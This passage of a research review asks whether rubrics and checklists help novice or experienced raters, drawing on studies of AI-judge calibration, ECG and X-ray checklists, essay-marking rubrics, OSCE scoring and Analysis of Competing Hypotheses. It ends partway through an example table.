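In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experienced scholars and journalists apply a fixed protocol to AI answers, and their labels are used to calibrate AI judges. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the protocol's standards, but the labels can't show whether the protocol improves human judgement. Blinding the raters doesn't solve this problem. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) acknowledges this about its own evaluation, in which the same 21-item rubric guided the AI's development and served as the human raters' form.

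Medical researchers call the general problem incorporation bias, and they have some evidence of how large it can be. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around tooth roots. In 34 of them, the label was a person's reading of the same image the AI analyzed, or its origin was unclear. One commercial product detected 92.3% of the diseased teeth when the standard was a consensus of people reading the same image, but 47.9% when the standard was a separate three-dimensional scan. Other differences between the evaluations may have contributed to the gap.

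Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026), in *Déjà Vu at Scale*, dealt with a similar problem in software by relabelling their data. Their program used similarity scores to detect duplicate test instructions, and their labelling rubric contained rules based on the same scores. On labels made without the scores, the program's best F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.822. Another version of the program had scored 0.906 on the original labels, but they say their sampling had inflated that figure.

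Planting known errors, as Farrow and colleagues did in medical answers, avoids the problem because the correct labels don't depend on anyone's rubric. Where that isn't possible, a separate group of experts can label the answers without seeing the rubric, although they may disagree more.

### Agreement reported as accuracy

A rubric can raise agreement by making experts repeat the same mistake. Two experts who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts, and who make their mistakes independently, agree 82% of the time. If both follow the faulty rubric from the previous example to the letter, they agree every time but are right on only 84%. In a study that reported only agreement, this would look like a large improvement.

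Consistency within a single rater's scores has the same weakness. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had an AI model mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were constructed so that the correct verdicts were known, and the model made mistakes on 4.7% of items. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the answers, was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and the correct ones. Independent mistakes at the same rate would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the model's mistakes were clustered, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate held constant, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

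*PReMISE* (2026), a method for evaluating the rubrics that AI judges use, measures how well a judge predicts preferences with and without the rubric, and reports agreement between judges separately. Studies of human raters can do the same in all four cells, as long as their answer key doesn't come from the rubric.

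## Do checklists help novices correct more errors than experts?

Diagnostic tasks are good for testing checklists because researchers usually know the right answer and can count errors before and after people use a checklist. The most direct comparison of novices and experts is the 2014 study of heart traces (ECGs) by Sibbald and colleagues.

### Six questions about a heart trace

An ECG shows the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads, and a single trace can contain several abnormalities. Sibbald and colleagues recruited 16 medical students as novices (2–3 years' experience of reading ECGs), 20 internal medicine residents as intermediates (4–5 years) and eight cardiology fellows as experts (8–11 years).

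Everyone read ten ECGs in their usual way. They then saw each trace again beside their own interpretation and used six questions to check whether they had got the heart rate right, scanned the whole strip for the rhythm, made sure that the axis (the overall direction of the electrical activity) was normal, and looked for enlargement in each chamber, poor blood supply in each region, and abnormal intervals between waves. A specialist who didn't know which group a reading came from counted each missed or wrong diagnosis as an error.

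| Average per person, over ten ECGs | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before the checklist | 32.4 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Errors after the checklist | 29.8 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| Errors corrected (± standard error) | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 1.0 |
| Share of initial errors corrected | 8.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

According to the abstract, novices "disproportionately benefited". They corrected an average of 2.1 more errors than experts (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 4.5), but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .20). The data also don't support the abstract's conclusion that clinicians at every level could use the checklist to fix mistakes. Experts corrected an average of 0.5 errors, with a standard error of 1.0, which is compatible with either a small loss or a gain about as large as the novices'.

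The paper's text gives the experts' figure as .05 instead of 0.5. The table is almost certainly right, since the experts' errors fell from 16.5 to 16.0.

Novices may have corrected more errors because they made more, which Sibbald and colleagues consider the simplest explanation. If experts had corrected 8% of their errors, as novices did, they would have fixed 1.3 each, and eight experts are too few to distinguish that from the 0.5 they did fix. Experts spent an average of 20 seconds on the checklist, against 80 for novices, so some experts may barely have used it. Nobody reviewed their readings without the checklist, so part of the improvement could come from looking twice.

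### Experts who did benefit

An earlier experiment by the same team did test rechecking without a checklist. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, asked 15 cardiology fellows, again with 8–11 years' experience, to read 12 difficult ECGs. The fellows then rechecked six of them without help and six with a similar checklist. Rechecking with the checklist removed 0.29 errors per ECG, or about 19% of the errors, compared with 0.03 per ECG without it.

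Without the checklist, a second look improved 8 of 89 readings and worsened 7. With it, 19 readings improved and 4 got worse. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that experts who simply look again repeat the routine that missed the error, while a checklist gives them a different routine.

These experts corrected far more errors than the eight in the 2014 study, who corrected only 0.05 per ECG, although both groups started with about 1.6. They also did slightly better than the 2014 novices, who corrected 0.26. So the two groups of experts differed by at least as much as novices and experts did in 2014. In groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference. The 2013 fellows may also have been unusually receptive to checklists, since they reported already using something like one on two-thirds of the ECGs they read.

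### Going back to the evidence

A checklist may help only if people can look at the evidence again. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013), in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, had 191 residents examine a simulator of a patient's heart and lungs, give a diagnosis, and then go through a checklist. The share with the right diagnosis rose from 46% to 51%. The researchers let a random half of the residents re-examine the simulator, and all of the gain came from that half, where ten residents switched to the right diagnosis and one switched away from it. In the other half, who had to rely on memory, two switched each way.

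This suggests keeping the AI answer and its sources open while rating it with the checklist. A rater who fills in the checklist from memory may gain nothing from it.

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, tracked the eyes of 16 cardiology residents as they rechecked 12 ECGs. The residents used a checklist for half of the ECGs and were only told to check their interpretation for the rest. They corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 without it. With the checklist, they also spent longer on each ECG (32 seconds rather than 21), looked at more of the leads (65% rather than 55%), and made a larger share of their eye movements within a single lead. They seem to have looked more closely as well as for longer, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the extra 11 seconds.

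The residents gained 0.27, almost the same as the 2014 novices and the 2013 experts. The team's studies therefore don't show that the benefit declines steadily with experience, although each study used different ECGs. In the 2015 paper, Sibbald and colleagues write that the relative benefit is similar at every level and that experts correct fewer errors because they have fewer to correct. The 2014 shares of 8.0%, 5.2% and 3.0% don't support this, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

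Sibbald and colleagues recommend this kind of checklist only where people know the important variables in advance, as with ECGs and chest X-rays. They consider it unsuitable for a patient with general fatigue, because nobody can predict which details will matter. The important details are similarly hard to predict for many open-ended questions to a chatbot.

### Judging first and checking afterwards

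Most of these experiments asked people for a verdict before showing them the checklist, and Sibbald and colleagues argue in the 2014 paper that this timing matters most. Experts often recognise a familiar ECG pattern at a glance. If they must work through a list from the start, they may have to abandon that method and keep each item in mind, which could overload them. A checklist shown after the verdict lets experts use their own method first, then adds a separate check.

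To support the argument, they contrast their results with a study of chest X-rays. Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss another, which is called satisfaction of search (SOS). Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, asked 20 radiologists to use a checklist while reading 57 X-rays, each shown once with and once without an added artificial nodule. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one. The area was 0.68 with the checklist, compared with 0.75 in an earlier experiment in which radiologists read the same X-rays and described their search aloud.

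Berbaum and colleagues suggest that talking aloud fits a radiologist's own way of searching, while a checklist imposes a different one. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a news report on the study, 18 of the 20 readers found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. Those who said they would consider using one scored lower than those who would not (0.64 against 0.71), perhaps because weaker readers felt they needed it more.

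This only weakly supports the timing argument. Berbaum and colleagues compared the checklist with talking aloud, not with ordinary reading, so talking aloud may have helped without the checklist doing any harm. They also had no novices and no group that used the checklist after reading.

The 2013 ECG experiment also tested the argument more directly. Sibbald and colleagues had predicted that experts who knew about the checklist before reading an ECG would find the task harder and make more errors, but the 15 fellows made fewer. They had the checklist from the start for six further ECGs and made 1.08 errors per ECG, compared with 1.58 when they read unaided and 1.21 after checking with the checklist afterwards. Nothing in this result suggests that the checklist hindered them. However, the ECGs were different and this stage always came last, so the checklist may not explain the difference.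 The fellows could also have waited to use the checklist until they had reached a verdict.

A more recent X-ray study also found that structure during reading did no harm. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight people report on 35 chest X-rays in free text and, at least two weeks later, report on the same images with a template that listed the findings to grade. Four were novices, medical students and junior residents who had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays, and four were residents who had reported about 4,500. The novices' agreement with a panel of expert radiologists stayed at a kappa of 0.54, while the experienced residents' rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but not significantly. Both groups took less than half as long with the template.

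The panel had used an itemised template to set the answers, and everyone used the template second. Both facts should have favoured the template, yet the novices were no more accurate with it. Both groups paid less attention to areas that the template didn't cover, such as the tops of the lungs. The researchers scored only the listed findings, so the results can't show whether readers missed anything in those areas.

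Medical students can find more abnormalities on chest X-rays when they use a checklist as they read them. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 40 students a 15-minute lecture and then gave a random half of them a checklist. On 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for those without it. Kok and colleagues reason that students lack the mental checklist that experienced radiologists already have.

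This result and the radiologists' poor scores in 2006 come from studies that used different images, checklists and comparison groups, and the radiologists had no unaided baseline. The contrast therefore does not establish a full reversal. None of these studies properly tested the timing argument, which would require randomly assigning both novices and experts to use the same checklist either during or after reading.

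### Do checklists take more mental effort?

The fellows in the 2013 ECG experiment reported about the same effort with a checklist as without one, although they should have reported more if checklists overload experts. On a nine-point scale, they rated their effort at 4.0 on average with a checklist and 3.9 without. When they were rechecking an ECG, the averages were 3.7 and 3.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checklist's effect on effort didn't clearly depend on whether they were reading an ECG for the first time or rechecking it.

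Residents in the simulator study found the checklist step easier than making a diagnosis before or after it. This is weaker evidence, because a checklist can be easy to go through and still make the whole task longer and more tiring. Khoobi and colleagues found that readers reported less effort with the template than with free text, though some of the difference may just be the effort of writing sentences. The residents in the eye-tracking study also rated their effort, but the paper doesn't report the results.

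These findings don't fit the overload explanation well. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the ECG checklist was easy to adopt because experts already knew the items. But under cognitive load theory, familiar items should be the most burdensome. The radiologists' complaints of tedium fit the motivation explanation better. Still, self-ratings are a crude measure of effort, and a study of 15 experts could miss a small increase.

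### Content and process checklists

Researchers distinguish two kinds of diagnostic checklist. A content checklist, like the one for ECGs, names the features to examine or the diagnoses to consider. A process checklist gives general advice on how to think, such as "consider the opposite", so its writer doesn't need to know about the particular case.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a process checklist called SLOW. It prompted people to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. The 76 participants ranged from students to senior doctors. Those who used the checklist solved an average of 2.8 out of ten cases, and those who did not solved 3.1. In separate interviews, students and doctors responded well to the tool and felt it improved their thinking, so raters'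 approval of a form is poor evidence that it works.

The trial can't show whether SLOW suits novices better than experts. Error rates didn't differ by seniority, which suggests that solving the cases, which were written to trigger common biases, didn't depend much on medical expertise. In addition, about three-quarters of the people who began the online test dropped out or gave unusable answers.

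Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared general and specific help for 90 medical students diagnosing six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Students working unaided were right 49% of the time. A general prompt to write down and rank possible diagnoses raised this to 53%, which wasn't a significant change.

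Another group also received a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for half of the patients. These students were right 75% of the time when the list included it and 43% when it did not. The drop below the unaided 49% wasn't significant. Average confidence rose from 59 out of 100 without help to 73 when the list included the right diagnosis and 68 when it did not, although the researchers had warned the students that it might be missing. Experienced doctors might notice more readily when the right diagnosis was missing, but none took part.

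Specific content doesn't guarantee that a checklist will help. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, randomly assigned 31 paediatricians to read ten children's ECGs with or without a checklist of ten warning signs, most of them with numerical thresholds. Paediatricians with the checklist detected 72.5% of the dangerous traces (sensitivity), compared with 79.2% for those without it, and correctly ruled out 83.3% of the other traces (specificity), compared with 79.8%. Neither difference was significant, but the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 15 percentage points.

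Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough for readers who lack specialised knowledge. If so, checklists would be least useful to people who know too little to apply the items. *Diagnostic Errors* also reports that a differential diagnosis checklist made no significant difference to trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery.

### Case difficulty and experience

The systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* covers only four checklist studies, including the two 2013 experiments on ECG experts and the heart simulator. A 2020 brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that some studies found checklists more effective for novices than for experts. The brief links this to case difficulty, since hard cases leave more room for improvement.

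A case that is hard for a student may be easy for a specialist, so difficulty could explain an apparent effect of expertise, but AHRQ calls the evidence on difficulty inconclusive. Kämmer and colleagues found that a list containing the right diagnosis helped, and not only on hard cases. Kok and colleagues found a benefit only on X-rays with several abnormalities, but they included just five other images. AHRQ also notes that most studies recruited students and residents. It adds that experiments may overstate the benefit of checklists because participants must use them on every case, which clinicians often don't do.

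Years in practice can be a poor measure of expertise. In the paediatric trial, doctors with at least 20 years' experience tended to be less accurate than those with fewer, but the difference was not significant. Costa-Orvay and colleagues analysed experience separately from checklist use, so their results don't show which doctors the checklist helped. They still write that novices benefit disproportionately from checklists, in nearly the same words as the 2014 abstract.

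The experiments closest to AI oversight come from cancer treatment. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) asked medical physicists to review automatically generated radiotherapy plans, half of which contained planted errors. Eight physicists with at least two years' clinical experience found 68% of the errors without a checklist, then 88% in a new set of plans with one. In a second experiment with 14 senior residents, those who used a checklist found 70% of the errors and those who didn't found 53%. Only the physicists' gain was statistically significant.

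Most of the physicists said their 90-item checklist was too long, and they complained that it repeated standard checks, so Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items for the residents. The physicists still found more errors with the long version than without it, although cognitive load theory suggests that such a long checklist could hinder experts. Practice may have contributed, because they always used the checklist in the second round.

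Only three of the studies described here measured the effect of structure at more than one level of experience. The table compares the least and most experienced groups in each.

| Study | Structure | Less experienced | More experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sibbald and colleagues, 2014 | Checklist after reading ECGs | 8.0% of errors corrected | 3.0% of errors corrected |
| Khoobi and colleagues | Template while reading X-rays | Kappa 0.54 → 0.54 | Kappa 0.62 → 0.66 |
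| Nealon and colleagues | Checklist while reviewing radiotherapy plans | 53% → 70% of errors found | 68% → 88% of errors found |

Novices gained more in only one of the three, and none of these small studies provides significant evidence that the gain depends on experience.

One of the planted errors in the radiotherapy plans suggests how a checklist could help experts more. The radiation coverage of the target tissue didn't match the prescription, and it takes experience to see where that tissue begins and ends. Half of the physicists noticed the error without the checklist, and all did with it. None of the residents noticed it without the checklist, and only one of six did with it. This fits earlier research that Sibbald and colleagues cite in the 2014 paper, in which experts were more likely to overlook information and novices to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

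## How do rubrics affect novice and experienced examiners?

Unlike most heart traces, an essay has no right answer, so researchers who study essay marking compare raters with one another or with reference scores that experienced markers have agreed on. Without shared standards, raters can disagree widely. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers from several professions to grade 300 essays on a nine-point scale, with no training. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The study helped to shape modern writing exams, in which raters share a rubric and train together beforehand.

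Most of the later research is on English tests for non-native speakers. Much of it compares one rubric with another, so it can show the effect of giving raters more or less structure, but rarely the effect of giving them none.

### Holistic and analytic marking

Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, asked four English teachers in Tunisia to mark 24 essays with a holistic scale and then with a multiple-trait scale, a kind of analytic rubric. The teachers agreed with each other more when they used the holistic scale. When they thought aloud while marking some of the essays, they worked in much the same way with both scales. The scores depended more on which teacher was marking than on anything else in the study.

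Four raters are too few to prove much, and all of them used the holistic scale first. But Harsch and Martin (2013) found a similar pattern, according to *A comparison of holistic, analytic, and part marking models in speaking assessment*. Their raters used one scale to give an overall score, a score for each of four criteria, and a score for each descriptor within those criteria. The raters agreed less as the scoring became more detailed.

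Agreement can be lower on an analytic rubric partly because holistic scores can hide disagreements. Suppose one rater would give an essay 3 for content and 5 for grammar, while another would give it 5 for content and 3 for grammar. If both average their impressions, they both award 4 on a holistic scale and appear to agree perfectly. On an analytic rubric, the same opinions produce two disagreements of two points each. Harsch and Martin concluded that holistic scoring had hidden differences of this kind. Lower agreement on an analytic rubric is therefore poor evidence that the rubric makes anyone judge worse.

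Barkaoui's 2011 study comes closest in essay research to the four-cell test, because it crossed marking method with rater experience. Novice and experienced raters marked essays on two topics, both holistically and analytically. Barkaoui analysed the scores with a Rasch model, which estimates each essay's quality and each rater's severity on a common scale, then measures how well each rater's scores fit those estimates.

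Experienced raters gave identical scores 26% of the time, compared with 20% for novices. They also marked more strictly, and their scores fitted the model better. Across both groups, analytic marking separated the essays into more distinct levels, with less error in the estimates. But raters agreed less and were more lenient when they marked analytically. Barkaoui attributed the lower agreement to real differences of opinion that the analytic scale captured better.

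An analytic rubric collects several scores for each essay, so the extra precision may come from averaging them rather than from better judgment. Averaging four scores from one rater halves the error of a single score if their errors are independent. That is unlikely, since a rater who likes an essay may score it higher on every criterion. If the errors correlate at 0.5, averaging four scores reduces the error by only about a fifth.

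Barkaoui's study found that structure affected the two groups differently. According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, a guide to training essay raters, novices and experienced raters were closer in severity when they used analytic scales than when they used holistic ones. The analytic scale may have taught novices to apply the experienced raters' standards. However, analytic marking made raters more lenient overall, and the experienced raters were the stricter group, so the gap may have narrowed mostly because they became more lenient. Measures of severity and agreement can't show whether that made their scores better or worse, because that depends on what the essays deserved. The result is compatible with structure helping novices and hindering experts, with it helping experts less than novices, or with neither.

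The increase in leniency may also be specific to Barkaoui's scales, since Wiseman (2012) found that raters were stricter with an analytic scale. The choice of method also affects candidates' results. In *A comparison of holistic, analytic, and part marking models in speaking assessment*, raters scored 240 recorded speaking tests both holistically and part by part, then scored 400 both analytically and part by part. About 30% of candidates in the first comparison and 50% in the second received a different English level depending on the method, although the scores correlated strongly. All ten raters were experienced, so these results don't show whether novices' scores would have shifted more.

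### How raters use a rubric

Experienced raters seem more willing than novices to use criteria that aren't in the rubric. Barkaoui (2010), in *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?*, had 31 experienced and 29 novice raters mark essays holistically and analytically, and explain each holistic score in writing. Both groups gave the most weight to how well the essay communicated, but novices gave more weight than experienced raters to the argument, and less to accurate language. The experienced raters were also stricter and more often cited criteria that weren't on the scale.

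Experienced raters' own criteria may reflect knowledge that the rubric lacks, or they may be personal preferences. For example, a teacher may draw on relevant experience to suspect that a student has memorised a paragraph, or may mark down short essays out of habit. A rubric that suppressed both kinds of criteria would make experienced raters' scores more uniform, but could make them more or less accurate.

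Think-aloud evidence is mixed. In *The impact of rater experience and essay quality on raters’ decision-making behaviors*, Sahan (2019) recorded 28 raters at Turkish universities as they marked 16 essays with an analytic rubric. Raters with medium and high experience resembled each other more than they resembled the least experienced group. Sahan suggests that raters may rely more on their own judgement and less on the criteria as they gain experience.

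Han (2020), in *Investigating the Combined Effects of Rater Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Cognitive Functionality*, found nearly the opposite when three experts and three novices scored recordings of people speaking English. The experts applied the rubric's criteria considerably more often and more skilfully. But they also noticed more, reasoned more and reflected more on their own scoring, so they may have done more of everything while thinking aloud. With only three people in each group, one talkative expert could also have greatly affected the comparison.

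*Experienced and Novice L2 Raters' Cognitive Processes while Rating Integrated and Independent Writing Tasks* (Tavassoli, Bashiri and Pourdana, 2022) compared 13 experienced and 14 novice raters in Iran. The groups differed significantly in how often they mentioned language use, spelling and punctuation, and organisation, but not content. Experienced raters gave slightly lower scores on a scale from 0 to 5 (3.46 against 3.64 for one essay and 3.00 against 3.28 for the other), which fits Barkaoui's finding that experienced raters are stricter. However, both essays were by the same student. The paper also describes another of Barkaoui's 2010 studies, in which the type of scale affected how raters worked more than their experience did.

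Novices can drift away from a rubric too. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a study by Joe, Harmes and Hickerson (2011), who trained eight faculty members and eight undergraduates to score speeches with a rubric covering 39 features. The undergraduates kept to the rubric more closely than the faculty at first, but over time they paid less attention to its features and more to things it didn't mention, such as whether the speaker used note cards. So a rater who departs from the rubric after some practice hasn't necessarily become an expert, and a rubric's influence on novices may fade even while they still have it.

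The aspects of an essay that raters talk about while scoring may not matter much for the quality of their scores. In *Expert/Novice Differences in the Focus and Procedures Used by Essay Scorers*, Wolfe and Kao (1996) asked 36 people to think aloud while scoring 24 essays with a holistic rubric. They defined experts by how well people scored with the rubric, not by years of experience. Experts worked more fluently than the others, but there was little evidence that they focused on different aspects of the essays. Winke and Lim (2015) used eye tracking, which shows what raters look at without relying on what they report, and found that a rubric's layout can affect how much attention raters give each category.

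Han's larger experiment also bears on whether rubrics overload people. Ninety raters scored 27 recordings holistically, with the rubric always in view, and took a separate test of working memory. Working memory didn't significantly predict how accurate, severe or consistent raters were, and its effect didn't depend on their expertise. If rubrics overloaded experienced raters, those with less working memory should have suffered most. But Han points out that seeing the rubric and replaying the recordings probably reduced the demands on memory. A form that required twenty separate scores might be more taxing.

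Expertise did predict accuracy in the same experiment, but only weakly. Han suggests the effect was small because the experiment measured general assessment experience, not knowledge of the particular test. A developer who recruits people for their years of teaching or marking may likewise gain little accuracy on an unfamiliar form.

### Was it the rubric or the training?

Novices often catch up with experienced raters fairly quickly. Weigle (1998) compared eight inexperienced and eight experienced raters before and after training. The inexperienced raters were less consistent at first and varied more in severity. After training, both groups had improved and were similar. Lim (2011) followed 11 raters over months of live exam marking. Some newcomers were initially less consistent or unusually harsh or lenient, but these differences disappeared in the following months.

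If Lim's raters used the same rubric throughout, the rubric alone can't explain why the newcomers improved. They had practice, and they may have had feedback or help from colleagues. The rubric may also have made their practice more useful, but a study that follows people using one rubric can't show this.

Attali (2016) tested a much shorter form of training. Forty-eight people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, scored 20 practice essays on a six-point holistic scale and saw the correct score after each one. This took 32 minutes on average. Eighteen did well enough to continue, and 14 of those scored another 100 essays without feedback. Attali compared them with 16 raters who had been scoring the same type of essay for at least nine months.

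The new raters' scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the reference scores, against 0.88 for the experienced raters. Attali calculated the reference scores from the experienced raters' own marks, which favours them in this comparison. In a fairer comparison, the two groups' scores predicted the same students' results on a second essay and a test of reading and reasoning about equally well. The new raters also rewarded length less. Overall, they nearly matched the experienced raters after only half an hour's training.

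The rubric probably contributed little to this result. Participants spent less than five minutes reading the materials before they began, and those who spent longer were no more likely to pass. They could consult the rubric and scored examples while they worked, but the training mainly gave them the correct score after each essay.

Selection could also explain part of the result. Fewer than 40% of participants passed the practice session, and among those who continued, practice results correlated at 0.73 with later accuracy. The session may have selected people who could already judge essays as much as it taught people how. Attali thinks participants did learn something, because their scores for any one essay never spanned more than three adjacent points, whereas the untrained readers in 1961 gave the same essay widely different grades. That comparison is loose, since 53 readers using nine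 grades will produce a wider range than 14 readers using six.

Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer (1992) came closer to separating the effect of training from that of background. They trained five of ten teachers and five of ten non-teachers to use a rating scale. Consistency was high in all four groups, including the untrained non-teachers, which left little room for training to improve it. With only five people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

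*Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* (Davis, 2014) gives more direct evidence on what the rubric adds. Davis recruited 20 experienced English teachers to score recordings from the TOEFL speaking test. In the first session they had no rubric and no training, only example recordings with their official scores, but their severity and consistency were already typical of raters in live exams. Davis then showed them the rubric, explained the scores of some examples, and had them practise with feedback. After this, they agreed more with one another and with the reference scores. Three further sessions over the next few weeks made little difference, although agreement with the reference scores continued to rise slightly.

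These teachers knew the subject well before they saw the rubric, and training that included it made them more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that rubrics generally hinder experienced people. But the training also included examples and feedback, and no comparison group practised without the rubric. The reference scores came from the official test, so part of the improvement may reflect teachers learning to apply that test's standards.

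Davis suspects that much of the effect came from the examples. The better raters reviewed them more often and took longer to decide, and Davis suggests that a written rubric may describe only part of what raters use to score. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* supports the use of examples. When raters compared students' writing with benchmark texts, scores varied less from rater to rater and still converged with both holistic and analytic scores. Examples may suit experienced raters particularly well, because they show the expected standard without prescribing how to reach a judgement.

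However, one kind of comparison made raters worse at distinguishing between speakers. When Davis asked them to decide whether two recordings deserved the same score, they did less well than when they scored each recording separately. Many found it hard to remember the first recording while judging the second. People comparing two written answers can look back at both, so they may not have this problem.

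Training can also let people judge before they see the rubric. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* recommends that trainees first read an essay, write down what they notice and give it an overall score. They then match their notes to the rubric's descriptors, and only later score with the full rubric. Clinicians in the ECG experiments likewise reached a verdict before using the checklist. The training procedure could help experienced examiners connect the rubric to what they already know, but nobody has tested it against ordinary training.

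To find out whether the rubric or the training helps, researchers would need to give some raters only the rubric, some only scored examples with feedback, some both and some neither, with novices and experienced raters in each group. Without such an experiment, we can't tell from trained novices catching up whether experienced raters would do better without the rubric.

Experience seems to matter more for some questions than for others, even after training. Royal-Dawson and Baird gave the usual examiner training to 57 graduates, trainee teachers, teachers and experienced markers, who then marked the same 98 students' work. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most questions, but non-teachers were slightly less reliable on the writing tasks and on questions about Shakespeare. *The assessment of writing ability* (1997) reports that expert and lay readers were both reliable when they scored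 the content of students' writing, but experts were more reliable on the use of language.

According to a framework in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2007), examiners can mark more accurately either because they have more expertise or because the task demands less of them. If a detailed mark scheme reduces the demands, it should help examiners with less expertise most. Experts should gain less because they could already meet those demands, but the framework does not predict that they would mark worse. Training may also help experienced examiners less. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* (2010) reports that earlier research had cast doubt on whether meetings to discuss the mark scheme are useful, at least for experienced examiners.

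### Do checklists undervalue expert performance?

Medical educators have long argued about whether checklists penalise expertise in the person being examined, not in the examiner. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between rooms called stations and do a different task in each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner scores them with a checklist, a global rating of the whole performance, or both. Hodges and colleagues (1999) found that experienced doctors scored higher than trainees on global ratings but lower on checklists.

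The usual explanation is that experts take shortcuts. Suppose a checklist contains 20 questions that a doctor might ask a patient with depression. A student who asks 15 of them scores 75%, even if they don't understand the answers. A consultant who recognises the problem after six well-chosen questions scores 30%. The checklist measures how thorough each of them was, but an examiner giving a global rating can reward the consultant's skill.

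Hodges and colleagues compared candidates, not examiners, with different levels of experience. Their result is easy to mistake for an expertise reversal, but it can't show whether a checklist makes an expert examiner less accurate. It does suggest one way this could happen. An expert examiner may realise that the consultant had no need to ask the other 14 questions, but still has to mark them as missing. A novice examiner who wouldn't have realised this loses nothing by following the list. To test this, researchers would need novice and expert examiners to score the same candidates with both methods.

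The original finding may not apply to most clinical tasks because, as Wood and Pugh point out, it came from only two psychiatry stations. They analysed scores from three sittings of a nine-station exam (27 stations in total), taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Checklist and rating-scale scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and rating-scale scores alone rose at only one. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive as rating scales to residents' level of training at most stations.

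Their study covers many more situations than the one by Hodges and colleagues, but a narrower range of experience. Fourth-year residents may still work through a case methodically and start to take shortcuts only after years of independent practice. If so, checklist scores could rise throughout training and fall later. Mental health interviews may also give doctors more freedom than many other tasks to depart from a standard list of questions.

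A broader review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) examined 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings to measure the same skill. According to *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020), the review found that the evidence for checklists was not as weak as people had thought. The review covered only checklists whose items have two possible answers, such as "done" and "not done". These checklists are probably the most likely to penalise an expert who skips a routine step.

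Newer checklists are designed to give more credit for skill. Some focus on the essential parts of a task, group small actions together, or give more points for important items and for doing them well. Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year medical exam to see how much these weights matter. The exam had 13 stations and 250 to 270 candidates. Examiners recorded each judgement as a letter, so they didn't know how many points it was worth.

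Removing the weights changed whether eight candidates, or 3%, met the standard. Homer and colleagues assume that about a tenth of candidates were borderline, and so estimate that the weights affected roughly 30% of borderline decisions. Checklist scores also matched the examiners' overall grades more closely with the weights. A checklist can therefore match an examiner's overall judgement more closely if its designers decide in advance which items matter most. But a candidate who skips an item for a good reason still loses the points, and the examiner can allow for this only in the overall grade.

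## Does breaking a judgement into steps help people with experience?

An examiner with an analytic rubric splits the judgement of an essay into several smaller ones. Intelligence analysts do this on a larger scale with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which scores every item of evidence against every possible explanation. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), structured techniques like ACH were largely optional until the 9/11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. A 2004 US law made them mandatory, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

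### How ACH works

The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. They work across each row, rating how well that item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They remove items that don't help to distinguish between the explanations, then add up only the negative ratings. They rank the explanation with the total closest to zero as the most likely. Finally, they check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items, report the conclusion, and list future events that would confirm or undermine it.

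The table below applies ratings from an example by Mandel and colleagues to an invented warehouse fire.

| Evidence | Electrical fault | Arson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wiring failed its last inspection | 2 | 0 |
| Fuses blew twice that week | 2 | 0 |
| The fire started beside the fuse box | 2 | 1 |
| Staff smelled burning plastic the day before | 2 | 0 |
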